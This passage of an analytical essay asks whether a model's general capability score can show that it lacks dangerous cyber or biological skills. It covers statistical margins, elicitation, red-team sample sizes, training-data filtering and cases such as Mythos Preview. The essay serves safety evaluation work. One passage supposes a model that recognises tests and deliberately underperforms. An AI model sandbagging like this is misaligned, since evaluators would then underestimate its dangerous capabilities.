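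The 33-point gap between the two forecasts for the same date comes from elicitation and specialisation, and is as relevant to M as the accuracy of either forecast. A general score that doesn't account for how hard someone will work to get the most out of a model can't explain any of this gap. The Decoder reports a similar effect in a Lyptus Research study of cyber tasks. With a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours. Raising the budget to ten million tokens increased this to 10.5 hours.

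### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber skills. If those skills had risen sharply while general ability rose at its usual rate, that would cast serious doubt on the premise that dangerous capabilities depend on general ability, at least for frontier models.

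Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes an index of cyber skills that can be compared with the general index. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34, re-estimates every benchmark's difficulty and slope, and then calculates each model's capability from the cyber results alone. This procedure forces the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so it can't show whether cyber skill is growing faster than general ability in the long run. It can still show a sudden jump.

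Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some commentators had thought the two models were level, partly because early test results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because scores on several older cyber benchmarks were already close to the maximum.

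Being seven months ahead of trend means only that the cyber score came early for its date. The general score could have come equally early, and apparently it nearly did. Anthropic described a "striking leap" by Mythos Preview over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. It also keeps its own version of the capabilities index, which uses internal tests as well as public ones. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. That line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

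The model's jump in cyber skill, seven months (interval 3 to 13), was only slightly larger than its five-month jump in general ability. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI and Anthropic used different benchmarks and different sets of models. But on this evidence, someone who knew only the model's general score would have expected most of the jump in cyber skill.

Anthropic's explanation supports the same conclusion. Claw Times, a news site, quotes the company as saying that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, cyber skill rises with general ability whether or not a developer intends it, as the dependence premise requires. But outsiders can't check the claim against the training data, and part of the improvement it describes was in coding specifically. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms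 at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models of most generations scored higher on software engineering than their general scores implied. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for the two latest models, but the gap in software engineering remained. Writing exploits may depend more on coding than on the other abilities that general scores measure. In that case, a low general score would be less reassuring for a model that codes well.

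The change from one model to the next was also abrupt. According to Claw Times, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This is consistent with a steep S-shaped curve, where a model near the bottom looks harmless but a modest rise in general ability takes its successor most of the way up. The steepness is reassuring for M, which is far below both models, provided that M is on the same curve.

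The evidence so far concerns exploit development. Finding flaws may depend much less on general ability. Epoch AI reports that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But the partners had up to $100 million in usage credits, and weaker models with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is heavily audited and had already been scanned by other AI tools, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw may be easier than discovering it, so this doesn't prove that a weak model could do both. Still, if the dependence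 premise is true for exploit development but doubtful for discovery, a developer can't defend it for "cyber" as a whole.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so anyone can download, run and modify them, provide another check. These models trail the best closed ones. If general ability determines cyber skill, the gap should be about the same on general and cyber tests.

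Several groups have estimated the gap.

| Ability | Source and date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Cyber, simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure covers the period since January 2026 and comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its findings. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on one model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A quick reading of the table suggests that open models are further behind on cyber than in general.

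The difference may come from how the general gap was measured. Epoch AI also expressed that gap in points, and got 8. It estimated that the best general score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures differ because progress comes in steps. An open model may match a closed one that is only four months old when the latest closed model is already well ahead. Open models look worse at cyber than their general ability implies if the general gap is measured by the age of the closed model they match, but about right if it is measured in points. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, so a lag of that size may have nothing to do with hacking.

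The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open models lagged further behind closed models on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and this held from beginner to expert level. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, lagged by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier even at its release.

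AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a cyber skill or because they lost track of a long task. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and it warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about any other capability. Taken at face value, though, the cyber results suggest that the same model can perform almost like a current one on short puzzles but be half a generation behind on a complete attack.

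GLM-5.3 shows a similar split. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model has to make flawed programs crash, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI thinks CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would explain why the two models scored so close together on it. A developer who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5.

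Across the class, cyber skill seems to follow general ability to within a few months. That supports a dependence between the two, but it doesn't show that a model some months behind the frontier is below the hazard threshold. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind, yet in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits before users had received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

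### Biology test scores and laboratory work

A cyberattack benchmark includes at least a small sample of the dangerous activity. Most biological weapons tests consist of questions, although the danger depends on what someone can do in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues directly measured whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to work with AI models from mid-2025 or to use only the internet. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The uplift ratio was about 0.8, and the models made no detectable difference.

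Only about four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the whole sequence. The results for single tasks lean the other way, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain that gap too. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

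Models of that generation did very well on written biology tests. In Anthropic's trial of planning on paper, Claude Opus 4 raised performance by a factor of 2.5. In laboratory work, most of that advantage disappeared or became too small to detect. A general score might therefore predict biology quiz results almost perfectly and still fail to predict the danger, because quiz results are only weakly linked to laboratory results.

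For M, the trial is more useful than the correlations. M's general score is well below those of the leading models of mid-2025. If those models gave novices little help in the laboratory, an ordinary weaker model should give no more, and M's developer can argue this without knowing the exact loading. But the argument depends on the trial's result, and a range that reaches 2.62 is compatible with substantial help. The trial also covered only novices on one set of tasks. Someone with a biology degree who needs help with a single step might get far more from the same model.

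### Predicting from a profile of demands

Zhu's three factors did slightly better than a single score by letting models differ in more than one way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) goes much further with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe describes each question by the abilities it requires and each model by the abilities it has, then compares the two.

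The researchers defined 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and features that make a question harder without requiring any particular skill, such as its length. A language model uses a written guide to rate every question on each scale, from 0 upwards. The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and tested 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A statistical model learns to predict from a question's demands whether a given AI model will answer it correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports an accuracy of about 88%, including on tasks the system had not seen.

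Suppose M handles level 4 on knowledge of software but only level 2 on planning. A general score would average these into a middling number. From a profile, we would expect M to explain a known software flaw well but run a 32-step attack badly, and those two predictions would call for different safeguards.

ADeLe can also help predict capabilities that no model has been tested for. Raters can estimate a task's demands from its description, so a prediction doesn't require P, Q and R to take the test first. This is the realist's task analysis done with measurements, and it has a record of how often its predictions come true. But that record comes from benchmark questions, most of which have a short answer. Nobody has compared ADeLe's predictions with the results of weeks of laboratory work. If novices fail at the bench because of something that none of the 18 scales describes, the profile will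 miss it, just as the single score would.

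## From average prediction to a claim that a model cannot

M's predicted score of 12% on the test of known cyberattacks is an average, so M may score higher. An inability argument needs an upper bound, a score that M almost certainly doesn't exceed. M's developer therefore has to show that M's residual is very unlikely to put its score above the hazard threshold. This likelihood depends on both how low the prediction is and how widely models' scores scatter around their predictions.

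### The margin below the threshold

Among models whose predicted result is exactly at the threshold, about half will turn out to be over it. To make an error rarer, the predicted result has to lie some distance below the threshold:

margin = z × standard deviation of the residuals

The value of z depends on the chance of error we accept. If residuals follow a normal distribution, z is 1.645 for a 5% chance, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

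For the standard deviation of the residuals, we can borrow 0.474, Zhu's typical error in predicting benchmarks that imitate paid work. The unit is the standard deviation of all models' results on the predicted test. The size of the residuals follows from the correlation between the general score and the test:

standard deviation of the residuals = √(1 − correlation²)

An error of 0.474 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. If the correlation were only 0.6, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 0.8, and every margin would grow in proportion.

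| Chance of error | Margin if the correlation is 0.88 | Margin if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| 0.1% | 1.47 | 2.47 |

To apply this to M, suppose cyber results have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across all the models that have taken the test. M's predicted result is 38 points below the 50% threshold, or 1.52 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.88, this gap exceeds even the strictest margin, and the chance that M is over the threshold is about 1 in 1,500. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 35, which meets the 5% standard but not the 1% standard.

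These chances describe a group of models. If a regulator excused 100 ordinary models from testing, each exactly at the 5% margin, about five would be over the threshold, and the regulator could not tell from the calculation which five.

### What is known and what is assumed

Only some of the inputs come from measurements, and for new kinds of cyberattack most of them are missing.

| Input | Known cyberattacks | New kinds of cyberattack |
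|---|---|---|
| M's general score | Measured, with some error | Measured, with some error |
| Correlation with the general score | Estimable from other models' results | Unknown |
| Shape of the residuals | Assumed to be normal | Unknown |
| Position of the threshold | Chosen by experts | Unknown, because there is no test |
| M is an ordinary model | Assumed, with support from its training record | Assumed, with support from its training record |

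Even in the middle column, the figure of 0.474 is borrowed from a different kind of task. P, Q and R lie on the fitted curve, but three models are too few to show how far others fall from it. The normal distribution is also a rough fit for a model this weak. Centred on 12% with a standard deviation of about 12 points, it implies that roughly a sixth of such models score below zero, which is impossible.

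For new kinds of cyberattack, where the correlation is unknown, a cautious developer might assume the worst, which is that it is zero. M's general score would then be useless, and the best prediction for M would be the average of all models, including R. The developer would have to show that this average is far below the threshold, but without a test nobody knows the average or the threshold.

### Several hazards at once

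A developer usually wants to claim that a model is safe in several respects. If M has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold for each of five hazards, and the errors are independent, the chance that it exceeds at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of claims. If the acceptable overall chance is 5%, each of the five hazards gets 1%, so the margin for each rises from 0.78 to 1.10. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, an ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, adapts the Bonferroni and Simes corrections to dangerous capabilities.

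The errors probably aren't independent. If testers failed to draw out a model's full ability on cyber tasks, the model may also be better than expected at biology. When errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is below 23%, but a model that is over one threshold is more likely to be over others. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one error at or below 5% whether or not the errors are independent.

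### Why these margins are probably too small

Lowering the allowed chance of error from 5% to 0.1% makes the standard fifty times stricter, but if residuals are normally distributed, the margin less than doubles. This is because large deviations are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If residuals have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are more common than a normal distribution implies, strict standards require much wider margins.

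If a few models are specialists, the residuals should have heavy tails. For example, if 95% of models have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the other 5% have specialised training that gives them residuals with a standard deviation of 1.47, in either direction, the overall standard deviation is still 0.474. At the margin of 0.78, the chance of error is 2.7%, lower than the 5% implied by a normal distribution. At 1.47, however, it is 0.8% instead of 0.1%, and reducing it to 0.1% would take a margin of about 3.

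In this mixed population, M's chance of being over the threshold is about 0.8% if we know nothing about its training, but about 15% if we know it is one of the specialists, even though its general score and predicted result are the same. Any claim that the chance is 0.1% therefore depends heavily on the no-exception premise.

Zhu's data contain a hint that the prediction errors have heavy tails. The version of Grok 4.3 that beat its predicted GDPval result did so by 1.14 standard deviations, while the typical error was about 0.35 standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance that any of the 96 models would beat its prediction by that much would be only about 5%. One case proves little, but 96 models are also far too few to show how large a one-in-a-thousand error would be.

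#### Old and new models together

The correlation may also overstate how well general scores predict a capability within a narrow group of models. As with hiring tests, a correlation looks weaker in a group that has already been selected. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt described a "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks admitted students. M's developer risks the opposite mistake of applying a correlation from a very mixed group to a narrow one.

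*The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, a paper on British medical exams, simulates 10,000 candidates taking an exam. The exam's reliability (roughly, how closely its results would agree with those of an equivalent exam) was 0.905 for the whole group. For the 1,565 who passed, reliability on the exams that followed was only 0.704. The typical error in a candidate's mark rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points. Reliability fell because the candidates who passed were closer in ability and so harder to tell apart, even though their marks were about as accurate as before.

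The same thing happens when researchers pool old and new AI models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the dominant factor, so models of the same generation differ much less than models across the whole set. Suppose cyber results have a standard deviation of 25 points across all models but 15 among models like M. If errors behave as they did in the exam, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 12 points in both groups, and the correlation among models like M is only about 0.61.

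A developer who reused the 0.88 would multiply 0.78 by 15 and ask for a 12-point margin, which has about a 16% chance of error. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a margin of 19 or 20 points. Stating the error in test points avoids this mistake, at least if the scatter is similar at all ability levels.

#### Weak elicitation

So far we have treated the results of P, Q and R as their real level of cyber skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that test results establish only a lower bound, since better elicitation might bring out more. If the results behind the curve are lower bounds, the 12% is a prediction of what testers would get out of M, and a determined attacker might get more.

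Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) express this as a formula in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They rank dangers on a single scale and estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Under their assumptions, the estimate is never too high and usually too low. If tests detect danger at a steady rate r per level, the chance that they miss the top g levels is exp(−r × g). If r is 1, a model two levels over the threshold would pass as safe about 14% of the time. If nobody tests those levels, r is zero and the model always passes.

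Better elicitation could easily remove much of M's margin below the threshold. If more effort would add 20 percentage points to the cyber results of models at M's level, the gap to the threshold would shrink from 38 points to 18, and the chance that M is over it would rise from about 0.07% to about 6%. A gain of that size is plausible, given that forecasters expected the best agents on a software repair benchmark to beat ordinary agents by 33 points.

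M's general score may be too low for the same reason. If M's developer put less effort into the mathematics and coding benchmarks than the developers of P, Q and R did, M's real score might be 135. Its predicted cyber result would then be 18%, and the chance of error would be about five times as high.

Developers can't measure the effect of methods that don't exist yet. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, as an example. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think it is hard to rule out that later advances in scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) will make AI systems dangerous. They conclude that an inability argument is cautious only if it has a large margin of safety.

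#### Test scores and real harm

The prediction is about a test result, not the real-world harm that the hazard threshold concerns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to determine whether a model has reached one.

Each step from general score to proxy task to real harm adds error. Suppose the general score has a correlation of 0.88 with the proxy task, and the proxy task has a correlation of 0.7 with the harm people could really do. If the general score is related to the harm only through the proxy task, the correlation between the score and the harm is 0.88 × 0.7, or about 0.62. The 5% margin then grows from 0.78 to about 1.3.

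Experts also have to decide which test result corresponds to the threshold. If models become dangerous at 30% on the cyber test but the experts chose 50%, M's gap is again 18 points and the chance of error about 6%. Finding this mistake would require evidence about what people can do with models that score 30%, not more benchmark results for M.

### Testing the model directly

The alternative is to give M the cyber test. If M fails all of 60 independent attempts at an attack, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate per attempt is below about 5%, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail 60 times in a row only 4.6% of the time. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n.

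Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided statistical test to decide whether an evaluator can claim that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator picks a success rate that would be unacceptable, runs a number of attempts, and makes the claim only if there are too few successes to fit that rate. For a rate of 5%, the claim requires 59 attempts with no successes, or 93 with one. They also describe a version in which the evaluator checks after each attempt whether the evidence is sufficient. This version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

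They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

A success rate below 5% also does not mean that a model cannot do the task. An attacker who could try 50 times with a model that succeeds in 4.9% of attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working Firefox exploit twice in several hundred attempts. If its success rate was 0.5%, it would have had a 74% chance of failing 60 attempts in a row.

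Detecting rarer harmful results requires far more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model produces a harmful result once in a thousand prompts, testers need about 3,000 prompts to keep the chance of seeing none below 5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model with that rate would give no harmful answers on it 59% of the time. At one harmful result per hundred prompts, 299 prompts are enough, so existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures.

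The attempts also have to be independent, and usually they aren't. If the 60 attempts are ten tries at each of six puzzles, a model that doesn't know the trick to one puzzle is likely to fail all ten tries at it. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per puzzle and ρ is the correlation between tries at the same puzzle. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 60 attempts provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 9%. In the worst case, all ten tries at a puzzle always end the same way, so there are only six independent trials and the limit is 39%. Kaur calls the division a rough approximation, but it correctly shows that correlation raises the limit.

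Kaur applies the same reasoning to human experts. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each written in response to the model's previous answer, has run only one trial.

Even a direct test requires extrapolating from test tasks to real attacks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026 main conference) studies when results on some tasks can guarantee performance on a whole family of tasks. It finds that when the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. Sixty failures on one simulated network would therefore be weak evidence that a model would fail on a very different one.

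### Two kinds of probability

The 5% in M's margin and the 5% in the direct test measure different things. The first means that 5% of ordinary models with M's predicted result are over the threshold. The second is an upper limit on M's own success rate per attempt. The 95% confidence attached to that limit means that if M's true rate were above it, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. It doesn't mean that M's rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on what we knew beforehand.

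Another thousand attempts at the cyber test would sharply lower the upper limit on M's success rate, while a thousand more mathematics questions would make M's general score more precise but leave its cyber residual as uncertain as before.

The two can be combined, because the general score can supply what we knew beforehand. Kaur uses the standard rule for updating odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model is dangerous / chance of the result if it is safe)

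Suppose M's general score leaves a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would succeed in 5% of attempts and a safe one never would. If M fails all 60 attempts, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.2%. If a dangerous model would succeed in only 1% of attempts, the same 60 failures lower the chance only to 2.8%.

The rule also shows why the quality of the testers matters. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign by that team would divide the odds that M is dangerous by nine, lowering the probability from 5% to about 0.6%. If the team instead got a harmful result from 90% of both dangerous and safe models, its failure with M would leave the probability at 5%.

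Kaur recommends checking a team's skill by trying it on a model known to have the capability. M's developer could use R for this. M's failures are informative if the testers get R to carry out attacks and get nothing from M, but if they get nothing from R either, the problem may be the testers. The check would fail with a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, because the team's success with R would then give a false idea of its chances with M.

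A low general score can therefore reduce the amount of testing a developer needs. Kaur describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the regulator instead started with odds of 1 to 19 that the model is unsafe, as for M, about 330 would be enough.

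## When general ability and dangerous ability come apart

A margin below the threshold protects M's developer only if M is an ordinary model, and the no-exception premise is that it is. We can check this premise against real cases, because some AI models already have general and dangerous abilities that differ sharply.

| | Low dangerous capability | High dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Low general score | Fits the inference | Defeats the inference |
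| High general score | Defeats only the claim that strong models must be dangerous | Fits both claims |

M's developer infers from M's general weakness that it is also weak at a dangerous skill. A strong model that lacks the skill doesn't undermine this inference, which assumes only that the skill requires general ability. Wrongly suspecting a strong model is also less serious than wrongly clearing a weak one, since the first mistake wastes some testing and the second may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

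### Biological models without a general score

Biological design models are the most specialized. They learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns to fill in missing parts of a protein and can then help predict how a mutation will affect it, but it can't solve word problems or write code.

A model like this has no results on the ECI's benchmarks and therefore no general score. If we gave it a score of zero for failing them all, premise 1 would be true, and we would wrongly infer from its poor arithmetic that it poses no biological danger.

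Developers of these models have withheld training data because of the danger. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi, and that the developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues think misuse of such models could help someone design a new pathogen.

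But they tested how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and they say that no benchmark yet connects this skill to real danger. Prediction is also only one part of a harmful project. A person would still need to know what to design and how to make it in a laboratory, and a protein model can't explain either. We don't know whether any biological model reaches a hazard threshold, and general scores can't help us find out.

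### Extra training and better tools

A small language model can also become a specialist through further training. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM Research's CyberPal 2.0 security models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters, matched or beat frontier models across cybersecurity benchmarks. The 20-billion-parameter model came first and the 4-billion-parameter model second at matching known vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right type of weakness. AISLE sells a specialised security system, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

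If the comparison is right, these models have large positive residuals on some cyber benchmarks. But sorting known flaws into types is routine defensive work, very different from breaking into a network. CyberPal is good evidence that extra training can raise a small model far above its general level on a narrow task, but not that the same training could push a small model past a cyber threshold.

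Tools can make up for a model's weakness. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's system found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, the heavily audited program in which Mythos Preview found one. This suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, and a general score usually leaves that software out. But AISLE's system has run on many models, including some of Anthropic's, so the result doesn't show what a weak model could do with the same tools.

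### Small models that recognised Mythos Preview's discoveries

AISLE's best-known claim concerns small models without special training or tools. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised the first flaw, which was fairly simple. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

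The models performed differently on a subtler flaw, which had been in the code for 27 years. One recovered the whole analysis, another recovered part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported the simple flaw in code where programmers had already fixed it. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the original code and the corrected code. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only one consistently recognised that the corrected code was safe, and three got it wrong every time. A model that called all code unsafe would also score perfectly on the original, so those three models' success there is weak evidence of skill.

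The models also had an easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them the right piece of code and often a hint about what to look for, and accepts that their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve searching on their own. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning software, gave several models only the right file and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, though some were much more capable than the models Fort tested.

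Fort didn't ask the models to build working attacks. The models reasoned fluently about how someone might exploit the simple flaw, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get round the main practical obstacle. Several suggested other methods, which Fort didn't test.

The small models could do one part of a cyberattack, which was to recognise a flaw in code that someone else had selected for them. Epoch AI notes that an attacker must find a weakness and also build an exploit for it. If a model succeeded at the first step 90% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and the two were independent, it would complete both in 1.8% of attempts.

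That low figure is reassuring only if the attacker relies on the model for both steps. Someone who already knows how to build exploits may need the model only to find flaws, and then the relevant figure is 90%. Fort also argues that many cheap models searching everywhere can find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. The argument is about defenders, but attackers can buy cheap models too.

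The models' rankings changed from task to task. The model that fully analysed the subtle flaw failed a simple exercise in recognising harmless code, while a smaller model from the same family passed. Thomson's theory predicts this for narrow tasks, and it makes M's low general score poor evidence that M can't recognise a flaw in code it is shown.

### Strong models that lack a dangerous skill

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. They varied only whether the text included material related to biological threats.

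To find this material, they listed suspicious terms and flagged documents that contained at least two. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to check the flagged documents and keep the ones that looked harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers made two cleaner sets. In the first, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The second kept the multiple-choice format but dropped any items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The filtered models again scored lower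 than the unfiltered one on this set, though a different safety method lowered scores further.

The filtered models had much less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model, but they did about as well on tests of general ability, which covered common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

The models were small and were tested with quizzes, and filtering removed only knowledge stored in the models themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a research paper summary that contained the answer, the models answered well. A search tool might restore much of the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues add that in such cases the model probably offers little uplift, since a person could use the search tool without the model.

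#### Larger models and other subjects

Several studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data has a greater effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

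Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, stored knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate parts of a model that a developer can switch off after training. Switching off a part had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. However, the study measured how well the models predicted text, which for cybersecurity is only an indirect measure of the ability to hack.

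Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models. They trained versions of ESM-2 with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and measured how much the models' predictions about mutations improved with size. The models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. Most of that shortfall came from a single family of viruses.

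In this experiment, filtering made results on the viral task rise much less steeply with model size. A loading may therefore depend on the models' training data as well as on the test, so a hazard's loading estimated from one set of models may be wrong for models trained on different data.

Filtering doesn't always work. Bengio and colleagues say it seems to suppress broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a case where one form of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also treats cyber skills as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

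#### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in July 2026, partly shows the same split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* places it close to Claude Fable 5 in general ability but behind Claude Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% versus 80% of the time), but it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

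Opus 5's cyber skill had nevertheless risen along with its general ability, which supports the dependence premise. Anthropic had also tried a more active approach with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro reports that the company experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce that model's cyber capabilities.

Safeguards can also cause a gap in test results. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable 5 might wrongly conclude that the model lacked these skills. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks exploit generation in Opus 5, so outsiders can't easily check how much of its gap comes from a real lack of skill.

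#### Filtering and the curve for M

None of these strong models is a counterexample to the inference about M, but filtering creates a problem for it. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier developers do some basic filtering of their training data. Suppose the developers of P, Q and R removed hazardous biology from theirs, and M's developer did not. The curve through the other models' biology results predicts about 18% for M, but M could score much higher because its training data still included that material.

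### Restricting the inference to ordinary models

M's developer can reply that the inference was meant only for general-purpose models with ordinary training data and no specialised training. I think this is reasonable. An instrumentalist would already restrict the inference to the kinds of model on which researchers have checked it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a similar condition about biological training data in a template policy for developers.

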